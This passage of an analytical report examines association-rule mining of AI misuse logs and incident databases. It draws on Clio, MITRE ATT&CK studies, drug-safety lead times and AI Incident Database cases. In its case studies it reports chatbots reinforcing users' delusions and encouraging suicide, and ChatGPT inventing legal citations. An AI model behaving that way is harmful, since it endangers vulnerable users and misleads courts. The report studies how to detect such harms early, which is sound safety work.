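| Session | 10,000 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 0.33 | 111 |
| Account | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 22 |
| Linked accounts | 990 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 33 |

Every row describes the same user behavior. Confidence rises as the records get larger, but lift is highest for sessions, because fraud and harassment are so rare in single sessions that even ten joint cases are far more than chance would predict. The session figures would suit a team designing a conversation filter, and the account figures would suit one deciding which accounts to ban.

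Heavy users have larger records, so they collect more false alarms. Suppose nobody misuses the product and two unrelated classifiers each wrongly flag one session in 1,000. If 1% of accounts have 1,000 sessions and the rest have ten, each classifier would flag about 63% of the heavy users but only 1% of the others. Across all accounts, the two alarms would have a lift of about 16. Comparing accounts with similar amounts of use would remove most of this effect.

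### One act, two alarms

The same words can also trigger two classifiers. Suppose that 100,000 sessions include 100 with real threats of violence, another 100 with attempts to buy weapons illegally, and 200 crime stories that trigger both the violence and weapons classifiers. Each classifier flags 300 sessions, including the 200 stories. The rule from violence to weapons then has a confidence of 0.67 and a lift of 222, although no session involves both harms.

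Reading 20 of the joint sessions would probably be enough to expose the mistake, which a significance test would not catch.

### Facebook's service logs

Facebook (now Meta) has mined its own logs on a large scale, but for technical faults rather than misuse. *Fast Dimensional Analysis for Root Cause Investigation in a Large-Scale Service Environment* (Lin, Curelea and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that searches for combinations of features that failures share. Unlike incident databases, the logs include successes as well as failures, so they can be used to calculate failure rates.

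Lin and colleagues changed two of the textbook measures. They defined support as the share of failures that contain a combination, rather than the share of all records that do, so a fault that is rare overall can still reach the threshold. They also replaced confidence with lift because rules about rare failures have low confidence, which drug-safety researchers had also found with rare reactions. Their example has 100 failures and a million other records, with one feature present in every failure and in 1% of the rest. The feature appears in 10,100 records, of which 100 are failures, so the confidence is just under 0.01, while the lift is about 99.

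One of Lin and colleagues' datasets covers millions of server events, about 10% of which are failures. Its 20 features expand to about 1,500 items. With a minimum support of 0.4, they found six rules with a lift above 7. Lowering the minimum support to 0.1 gave 1,200. To shorten such lists, they dropped a longer rule if a shorter one had a similar or higher lift. They dropped the shorter rule if the longer one had a much higher lift and covered nearly the same failures. With a minimum support of 0.1 and a minimum lift of 1, these filters kept 2% of the rules.

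They tested the tool on a fault engineers had already diagnosed. A group of servers had failed to come back online after maintenance, and experts had needed hours to trace the problem to a combination of firmware version, component model and server model. On the historical data, the tool found the same three features in two seconds. It also found other combinations with identical support and lift, so an engineer still had to decide which one made sense.

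The tool worked well, but its task was easier than mining misuse. Engineers could check whether a server came back online, whereas misuse labels come from a classifier and may be wrong. The engineers also knew which failure they wanted to explain. For logs with many kinds of failure at once, Lin and colleagues set a much lower support threshold and sent all the high-lift rules to the teams that ran the services. They report that this helped engineers find and fix problems, and it is closer to what a safety team would need.

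### Rules from cyberattack reports

Cyberattack reports are closer to misuse in subject, but they contain no examples of ordinary use. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by the attacker's goal and cites the published reports that describe them. In *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Rahman and Williams (2022) used the catalogue's records of known techniques for 115 cybercrime groups and 484 pieces of malware. They mined these 599 records with a minimum support of 0.10 and minimum confidence of 0.15.

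The search found 376 rules between single techniques and 4,670 longer ones, and the confidence threshold removed none of them. Each rule needed a support of at least 0.10, and no technique appears in more than 62% of the records, so no rule could have a confidence below about 0.16 (0.10/0.62), which is also the lowest in the results.

Rahman and Williams ranked the rules by confidence and did not report lift, but lift can be calculated from their figures.

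| Rule | Support | Confidence | Base rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing → victim opens something malicious | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 4.5 |
| Identifying users → gathering system information | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 1.8 |
| Decoding hidden files → hiding files | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Phishing → running commands or scripts | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.3 |

Of the ten highest-confidence rules linking one technique to another, six predict that the attacker runs commands or scripts, which 62% of attackers do anyway. All six have a lift between 1.3 and 1.4. The phishing rule at the top of the table is much stronger, but it is nearly true by definition, since phishing seldom works unless the victim opens something.

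Some of the weaker associations could arise because analysts describe some attackers more thoroughly than others. Each record lists between three and 64 techniques. Suppose that half the records are detailed and list each of two unrelated techniques 80% of the time, while the other half are brief and list each 40% of the time. The two techniques would appear together in 40% of records, with a lift of 1.11. The most frequent pair in the study also appears in 40% of records, with a lift of 1.15.

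Rahman and Williams acknowledge that the catalogue contains only what experts detected and wrote down, and that MITRE's partly automated mapping of reports to techniques may have introduced bias. They also suggest that few records mention attempts to gain higher privileges because defenders may detect them less often than other steps.

The researchers were less careful about rare techniques. They concluded that six of the 14 attacker goals were independent of the others because none of the six appeared in their network of stronger rules. But four of the six had no technique that reached the support threshold of 10% of the records, so no rule about those four could have appeared in the network, whether or not they were independent.

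### The same catalogue with a lower threshold

Rahman, Basak and colleagues (2024), in *Attackers reveal their arsenal*, found links that the earlier study had missed. They set a much lower minimum support of 0.005, which is four of their 667 reports. They also used each attack report as a record, instead of everything known about a group. One group can carry out separate attacks years apart, and putting them in a single record makes it look as if the group had combined techniques from different attacks.

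The search returned 13,622 rules. Rahman and colleagues kept the 425 pairs that passed a chi-squared test and had a phi of at least 0.20. Phi is a correlation that is 0 for unrelated items and 1 for items that always appear together. One of the strongest pairs links preparing online services before an attack with moving stolen data to cloud storage. It has a phi of 0.56 but appears in only 2% of reports. The 2022 study had classed preparing resources as independent of other goals.

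Some of the rarest pairs may be coincidences. Two techniques that each appear in 18 reports, and appear together in four, would just reach a phi of 0.20. The chi-squared test gives such a pair a p-value of about 0.0000002, but Fisher's exact test gives about 0.0009. The 452 techniques in the reports can form more than 100,000 pairs, so chance alone should produce some overlaps of this size.

The study also handled duplicates in a way that AI incident databases could copy. The researchers checked by hand whether pairs of reports that named the same group or malware described the same attack. This was true of 95% of pairs published within a month of each other, 85% of those one to two months apart, and 15% of those two to three months apart, so they merged such pairs when the gap was two months or less. They then merged any reports connected through a chain of these pairs, which could occasionally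 combine separate attacks by a busy group.

Two of the researchers read five reports for each of the 425 pairs to find out why the techniques occurred together. In 163 pairs, one technique followed the other during an attack. In 123 pairs, or 29%, carrying out one technique also meant partly or fully carrying out the other. These pairs are the nearest published equivalent of two classifiers flagging the same act. If misuse labels overlap as much, almost a third of the rules mined from a log could reflect overlapping labels rather than separate acts, though a company could reduce that share by defining its categories more narrowly.

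Rahman and colleagues also checked their 425 pairs against 125 newer reports and found 228 of them at least once. This is a fairly weak test for common techniques. Two unrelated techniques that each appear in 10% of reports would appear together at least once in 125 reports about 72% of the time. If each appears in 4% of reports, which is close to the average in the newer reports, the chance is about 18%, so a recurrence is better evidence of a link between less common techniques. The researchers did not compare the number of recurrences with the number expected by chance.

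MITRE ATLAS is the version of the catalogue for attacks on AI systems, but there is much less public evidence about these attacks. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 89 real attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AIID. With 89 scenarios, a support of 0.005 would be less than one scenario, and a support of 0.10 would be about nine. Krawczyk and colleagues also found that most AIID reports have only basic details, because contributors fill in the optional labels inconsistently. Anyone who wanted to repeat these studies for AI would have to code the records first.

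### Clio and conversations without preset labels

Anthropic's Clio system finds patterns in conversations with its Claude models without predefined categories (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). For each conversation, it records features such as the topic, language and number of turns, using a language model where necessary. It converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar topics, and groups them with k-means. A model then names each group based on a sample, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

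K-means suits this task better than it suited the crash data, where the numbers assigned to car makers were arbitrary. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has already found misuse that was invisible in single conversations. Tamkin and colleagues report that it uncovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines, and that Anthropic then banned the accounts. Apriori would have required analysts to create a code for search spam first, but Clio did not.

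Clio groups conversations by one feature at a time, so unlike Apriori, it does not search for combinations of features. Analysts can colour the groups by a second feature, such as language or a safety classifier's score. The researchers used this to find that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. Comparing a topic's share in one language with its share in other languages is close to calculating lift. A company could use Clio's features as items for Apriori, which would then search for frequent combinations of them.

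The published results exclude business customers, including everyone who reaches Claude through its API, so they would miss misuse through other companies' products. More generally, Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, app developers and partner companies, none of which sees all of them.

### Privacy as a minimum support

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example cut-off. If a company analyses a random 1% of its conversations, a new kind of misuse would need to occur in about 5,000 conversations before 50 appeared in the sample. One person with thousands of harmful conversations might never appear in the output, because the group would contain only one account.

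These limits protect privacy. A rule based on two or three people may describe them well enough to identify them, so the rare combinations that interest a safety team most are also the riskiest to publish. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it identifies even a small group, such as a village of 100 people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in Clio's final output, but they note that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries.

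Association rules are computed from counts, which are easier to protect than the logs themselves. Under differential privacy, a company adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether any one person is in the data. Noise of five or ten records hardly affects a count of 5,000, but it makes a count of 3 meaningless. Outsiders could therefore learn about common combinations with little risk to users, but new combinations, which appear in only a few records, would stay inside the company.

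### What the monitors miss

Even a company's own analysts can mine only what a person or an automated system has detected. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan et al., 2025) found that people reported 38.3% of generative AI cloud incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Many of these monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. The generative AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. Monitors' reports were also more likely than people's to be false alarms (11.0% versus 6.6%).

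The study by Yan and colleagues covers faults in running the services, so its percentages may not apply to misuse. Monitors could easily miss a larger share of misuse than of faults. Customers have good reason to complain when a service breaks, but a user who successfully breaks the rules has none, and the victim may not know which product was involved.

Adding complaints and staff reports to the log would fill some of the gaps. The analyst should then include an item for how each incident came to light, because the crash data showed that mining can easily produce rules that reflect how incidents were reported.

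### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders can't check any of this without the company's help. Tamkin and colleagues mention that companies also have a commercial reason to keep usage data private, since competitors could use it to learn about the companies' customers.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to incident investigators on request. This material would greatly improve the coding of individual incidents, but public databases usually lack it because it is sensitive. Ezell and colleagues expect an incident to have several causes at once, in the system's design, its surroundings and the agent's errors. Their scheme would therefore give Apriori more combinations to count than a scheme with one cause per incident.

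Researchers could not tell from incident files alone how often the same features occur in harmless sessions, so a company would also have to release counts from its ordinary traffic. With 20 categories of misuse there are only 190 pairs, so a table with the number of accounts in each category, in each pair and in total would fit on a few pages. Researchers could use it to calculate the lift of every pair without seeing any conversations.

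## Whether a rule would have appeared before the harm was named

The most direct way to test whether a rule would have given early warning is to run Apriori on the database as it stood on an old date, save the rules, then move the date forward by a month or a quarter and repeat. The lead time is the gap between the first run that produces the rule and the day people recognised the harm. Drug-safety researchers have tested disproportionality measures this way several times. For AI incidents, the public records allow only rough reconstructions.

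### How hindsight gets into old records

The test needs a copy of the database saved at the date being tested, because editors keep changing the records. For example, Incident 505 in the AI Incident Database, *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*, is dated 27 March 2023 but has codes from MIT's risk taxonomy, which MIT researchers first published in August 2024. A run for March 2023 that used these codes would rely on information from 17 months later.

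Titles and descriptions change too. The AI Incident Database once listed Incident 1106 with one news report and a title that named only ChatGPT. The entry is now titled *Chatbots Allegedly Reinforced Delusional Thinking in Several Reported Users*, has four reports, and also covers Microsoft's Copilot.

Publicity about a suspected harm prompts people to report old cases. When Sweden's medicines agency announced in August 2010 that it was investigating narcolepsy after the swine-flu vaccine Pandemrix, the WHO's global database held three such reports. By June 2014 it held 752. Almost any method would find the association in the 2014 data, but only a fairly sensitive one would find it in the 2010 data.

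Researchers can make a method look better than it is by testing it only on harms that turned out to be real. The same settings would have produced other rules on the same dates, and somebody would have had to investigate those too. The result also depends on whose recognition of the harm counts, since a few specialists may know of a pattern long before regulators or the public do.

### Lead times in drug safety

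In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues at the European Medicines Agency re-examined past reports in EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects. An alert required at least three reports and a proportional reporting ratio whose lower 95% confidence limit was above 1. Between September 2003 and March 2007, regulators added 532 reactions to the official information on 191 products, 405 of them medically important.

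For 217 of the 405 reactions (54%), the alert came before regulators had raised the problem through their usual methods. For 79 it came afterwards, and the other 109 never triggered an alert during the study. The early alerts were 2.45 years ahead on average. If the other 188 reactions count as no gain, the average gain across all 405 was about 1.3 years.

The early warnings also took a lot of work to find, because the method produced 1,561 alerts that needed further evaluation, or 7.2 for each one that flagged a problem before the regulators did. A drug agency with paid reviewers can probably handle that workload, but the AIID's volunteers and editors would find it harder. The EMA study concludes that agencies should use statistical screening to supplement their established methods.

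French researchers found a shorter lead time with a stricter definition of recognition. In *Early Detection of Pharmacovigilance Signals with Automated Methods*, Ahmed, Thiessard and colleagues (2012) reran five automated methods every month on France's national database from January 1996 to July 2002. They compared the alerts with 243 investigations that a national expert committee had opened. The best method detected 87% of the signals with more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the committee acted. That percentage excludes signals with three reports or fewer, which most resemble a new AI harm.

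Many other studies use the date a warning appeared on a drug's label, which can overstate how early a method detected the harm. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, warn that internal investigations at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can begin up to two years before the label changes. An alert one year before the label change might therefore have given the agency no new information.

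A test of the FDA's main algorithm used 62 reactions that were added to drug labels in 2013 and 75 unrelated drug-reaction pairs. With data up to the third quarter of 2013, the area under the ROC curve was 0.81. With data only up to the end of 2007, it was 0.70, so the algorithm still had some predictive value about five years ahead. But the real reactions already had a median of 11 reports by the end of 2007, and few new combinations of AI harms would reach that count.

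The same study gives a reason to question a minimum count of 3. When the researchers searched medical articles instead of patient reports, flagging a pair after one article worked much better than flagging it after three. The F-score, which combines the share of real reactions found with the share of alerts that are real, was 0.65 with one article and 0.34 with three. Earlier work had used three articles, but had tested that threshold on reactions that were already well known.

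Small counts remain difficult even with recent methods. In *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026) followed 69 new drugs quarter by quarter from 2016 to 2019. The information component, the measure based on the logarithm of lift, flagged 50.1% of later label additions in time, and 16.1% of its alerts were correct. Among drug-event pairs with three reports or fewer, it flagged only 10.9% of the additions in time, and 8.9% of its alerts were correct.

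Haguinet and colleagues improved on this by assessing each reaction with added evidence from medically similar ones. Swelling of the eyelid and swelling around the eye, for example, have separate codes that lie far apart in the standard dictionary. Adding this evidence raised the share of the rarest pairs caught to 26.0%, with no loss of accuracy. Alerts came more than five months earlier on average, although part of that figure comes from assigning a detection date of early 2020 to reactions that only one method caught.

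A similar method could use records about mania or emotional dependence to strengthen the evidence from a few AI records about delusions. Someone would first have to work out which AI harms resemble each other, whereas drug-safety researchers could get this information for drug reactions from existing medical dictionaries.

Slow reporting also delays alerts, whatever statistical method is used. According to *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, an alert linking the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin to muscle breakdown would have come four to seven months sooner if each report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction. The delay for AI incidents can be much longer, because a case often becomes public only when a family sues.

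### Chatbots, self-harm and delusions

Incident numbers in the AIID give a rough date of entry, assuming editors assign them in order. Atherton reports that the database logged incidents 1153 to 1253 between August and October 2025. The table lists eight early or prominent cases on this basis. The last two columns show whether a coder could reasonably have applied an item for self-harm or delusion, not whether the AIID did so.

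| Incident | Date in the AIID | Probable entry | Self-harm | Delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 505, Belgian user of Chai | 27 March 2023 | On or after that date | Yes | Arguably |
| 1106, several chatbot users | 13 June 2025 | June to early August 2025 | Arguably | Yes |
| 1151, Jacob Irwin | 26 May 2025 | June to early August 2025 | No | Yes |
| 1190, Sophie Rottenberg | 18 August 2025 | August to October 2025 | Yes | No |
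| 1192, Adam Raine | 11 April 2025 | August to October 2025 | Yes | No |
| 1204, Stein-Erik Soelberg | 5 August 2025 | August to October 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| 1253, ChatGPT users in crisis | 27 October 2025 | Late October 2025 | Yes | Unclear |
| 1259, Zane Shamblin | 25 July 2025 | November 2025 or later | Yes | No |

The Irwin case, the Soelberg case and the composite Incident 1106 clearly involve delusions. The AI Incident Database describes Irwin's manic episodes after ChatGPT affirmed his theory of faster-than-light travel, and it links Soelberg's murder of his mother and his suicide to delusions that the chatbot reinforced. With only these three cases, a rule linking chatbots with delusions could not have reached a count of 3 before 5 August 2025, the date of the Soelberg case.

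By then people were already calling the pattern psychosis. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), dated 20 May, describes users who believed the AI was divine or had awakened them as prophets. It drew on a *Rolling Stone* feature and posts on Reddit. Futurism published *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) in June. In it, Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, accepted the term as accurate. The rule would have appeared at least 11 weeks after the OECD's record.

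More generous coding doesn't help much. *Deaths linked to chatbots*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, mentions that the Belgian user believed he could give his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. If that counts as a delusion, Irwin's case becomes the third, but its number places it after Incident 1106, which is dated 13 June. Splitting Incident 1106 into one record per person would also bring the count to 3, but no earlier than June. However, the table is not a full export of the database, and two more suitable records from before 20 May, together with the Belgian case, would have reversed the result.

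According to *Chatbot psychosis*, also copied from Wikipedia, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed in the November 2023 issue of *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. That was 18 months before the OECD's record. When he returned to the subject in August 2025, he had received numerous emails from users, relatives and journalists. So one specialist had predicted the pattern from the way chatbots work, and journalists had found it by interviewing families, before the AIID had three records of it.

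All this assumes a code for delusions, which the AIID's MIT classification does not have. The Belgian suicide and the delusion cases have the same four codes in that classification: overreliance and unsafe use, caused by AI, after deployment, and unintentional, so Apriori would treat them as identical.

The rule for self-harm is harder to judge because the answer depends on what counts as naming the harm. Newspapers reported in March 2023 that a chatbot had encouraged the Belgian man to kill himself, and a Belgian minister called the case "a serious precedent". If that counts, the harm was named after one record, and no rule with a minimum count of 3 could have come first.

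Recognising a pattern takes more than a single news story, however. The OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that in September 2025 parents of two dead teenagers told the US Congress that chatbots had coached or influenced their children. It also mentions lawsuits and a federal inquiry. An analyst could use the month of the testimony as the date of official recognition.

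Mengesha and colleagues matched two AIID incidents from 2024 to their question about chatbots and self-harm. The Belgian case brings the total to three. One of the 2024 incidents is probably the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI. He died in February 2024, and the case became widely known when his mother sued that October. A rule could then have appeared up to 11 months before the hearing in Congress, if both 2024 cases entered the database promptly and coders had an item for self-harm.

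The evidence for such a rule would have been weak. Suppose that chatbots appeared in a tenth of all records and that these three were the only ones about self-harm. All three would involve a chatbot by chance one time in 1,000. That probability is low enough to pass a single test at the 5% level, but it is above the 0.00018 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for 276 pairs.

The AIID now has something close to a code for self-harm in its list of harmed groups. The label *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation* appears on the entries for Raine, Rottenberg and Incident 1253. Among the cases in the table, the label's count reached three only in late October 2025, after the hearing. Editors usually create a label like this once they have noticed that the cases belong together. Older records may carry it too, but if editors added it later, using it in a backdated test would introduce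 hindsight.

The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Allegedly Encouraged 23-Year-Old Texas User's Suicide During Extended Conversations* dates Shamblin's death to July 2025 and his parents' lawsuit to November, so sorting by date of death would place the record about four months too early.

The OECD's monitor has more useful codes for these deaths. Its record *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) lists children, chatbots, physical harm (death) and psychological harm, so Apriori could produce a rule from chatbots and children to death. It could not produce a rule about delusions, because the record codes mental harm only as "psychological".

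The monitor would also reach a count of 3 too easily. It has one record for the August 2025 lawsuit, another for the September hearing, and a third from March 2026, the OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026), but the three appear to describe only two deaths. News about the pattern itself adds more support. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* (2025) combines suicide, homicide and psychosis in a single record, which would strengthen every rule connecting them.

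These records are too limited to judge Apriori in general, but they suggest that a rule about delusions is unlikely to have appeared before the term "ChatGPT psychosis". Whether a rule about self-harm would have appeared before that harm was recognized depends on which date counts as recognition and on a code that nobody is known to have applied at the time.

### Fabricated citations in court filings

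The link between fabricated text and court filings became famous through *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in New York in which lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. On 4 May 2023, the judge ordered them to explain themselves, and newspapers around the world reported the story later that month. By the end of May, a federal judge in Texas had started requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text in their filings.

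A minimum count of 3 requires at least two more incidents after the New York case, so the rule could not have appeared before the harm was named. A Colorado lawyer's motion citing invented cases made the news in June 2023, and a similar filing for Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen did so in December. If these were the next two incidents in the database, the count reached 3 about seven months after the New York case became famous. Other incidents could shorten that delay, and slow data entry could lengthen it.

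The codes would have been a problem here as well. When Li and colleagues adapted an older list of AI failures to generative AI, they split hallucination off from the list's general category for implementation failures. With the older list, Apriori could at best have linked court filings with implementation failures, a category that would also cover many errors unrelated to invented text. None of the seven domains in the MIT taxonomy is about courts, so an analyst would also have needed a separate item for the setting.

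Counting cases helps more when each one looks ordinary on its own. A doctor may see nothing odd in one patient's heart attack, so only the total can reveal that a drug raises the risk. But a judge who looks up a precedent and finds that it doesn't exist can spot the problem from that one case. Many AI harms that reach the news are also strange enough for somebody to notice the first time. Apriori is more likely to detect ordinary-looking failures early, such as small billing errors or wrongly rejected applications, but those seldom reach a public database.

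### Harms that have no code

A harm that has no code cannot appear in a rule at any threshold, as with the delusions in the ten-record example. Coders put such a harm under the nearest existing code or leave it out, so its cases either strengthen a rule about something else or are not counted.

Li and colleagues started from two published lists of harms. While reading their 499 incidents, they found one harm that the earlier literature had missed, named it "overburdening ecosystems", and included it in their taxonomy of 41 harms. An analyst who had run Apriori on the same incidents, labelled using the original two lists, could not have found this harm, however many incidents involved it.

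One new harm out of 41 suggests that the earlier lists were fairly complete for incidents that reach public databases, though not necessarily for AI harms in general. Li and colleagues point out that their sources define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years rarely appear. Neither reading the reports nor mining them can recover harms that the reports leave out.

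A catch-all code can help a little. If coders mark harms that fit no existing category as "other", Apriori can show that "other" often appears with, say, companion chatbots, and someone can then read those reports. This works only if coders don't force unfamiliar cases into familiar categories.

### Finding new items in the text

Software can also search the wording of the reports for possible items. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, the study of 3,494 OECD records, compared the vocabulary before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Terms about facial recognition and autonomous vehicles gave way to "ChatGPT", "hallucination" and "jailbreak". An item list from 2021 might well have lacked all three, so the comparison finds gaps in an old coding scheme.

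It doesn't show how early anyone could have found them. The researchers chose the dividing date with hindsight and analysed all the records up to October 2024 together. They also dropped any word that appeared in fewer than ten records, which is a stricter minimum than the count of 3 used above. Their data contain about 96 records a month after ChatGPT's release, so a word that appeared in 1% of new records would have needed about ten months to qualify. (Before the release there were 12 a month. The study calls this a 4.6-fold increase, but its own figures make it eightfold.)

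New words also tend to appear in reports after people have named the harm. "Psychosis" is in the OECD's record from May 2025 because people were already using the word. Topic models and clustering might have detected the pattern earlier by grouping stories about prophets, worried spouses and hospital stays before anyone had a term for it.

K-means would suit co-occurring harms less well than latent Dirichlet allocation, the best-known topic model. K-means puts each record in exactly one group, so a report about both delusions and suicide would have to go in one or the other. Latent Dirichlet allocation treats each report as a mixture of topics, and an analyst could use every topic whose share of the report is above some cut-off as an item for Apriori.

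In the OECD study, the methods agreed most on large, familiar subjects. Their groupings matched for 84% to 89% of autonomous-vehicle incidents and 66% to 68% of facial-recognition incidents. The methods would probably miss a new harm with five reports by putting it in a larger group. Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations without preset labels, has found previously unknown misuse, but it analyzed far more text.

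Embeddings, lists of numbers like those Clio uses to group topics, let software compare a new report with everything already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used them on 3,805 AIID reports to rank existing incidents by their similarity to each new report. Including the description as well as the title improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. The method was designed to help editors attach new reports to known incidents, so it always offers the closest existing incident and never proposes a new category.

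An editor could also use the same tool to find and read the reports that match nothing well. The AIID's page for Incident 1106 lists three incidents that software chose as similar: a computer program that fired an employee, a predictive-policing system and a tool for scoring criminal defendants. None involves delusions. Either the software was poor or the database held few similar records, and a person could have found out which in a few minutes.

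Language models are the most flexible source of new items, since they can generate a new description of a harm instead of choosing from a list. They are also the hardest to test fairly on old records. A model from 2026 has been trained on text about AI psychosis, so it may identify the pattern in the Belgian case from 2023, which nobody would have done at the time. A fair test would need a model whose training data ended before the date of the frozen database. The same problem affects any summary or code that a newer model has produced for an old incident.

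Testing rules forward in time avoids this. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes such a test. In May 2014, the team scored pairs of a new drug and a serious reaction that had at most 30 reports, from at least two countries. The score depended on how complete, recent and geographically spread the reports were, and on how disproportionate their number was. Reviewers then worked down the list from the highest score and sent some pairs for in-depth assessment, without knowing which would turn out to be real. An AI incident database could do much the same by publishing a dated list of its mined rules and proposed new items every quarter, then checking a few years later which had appeared before news coverage of the harm.
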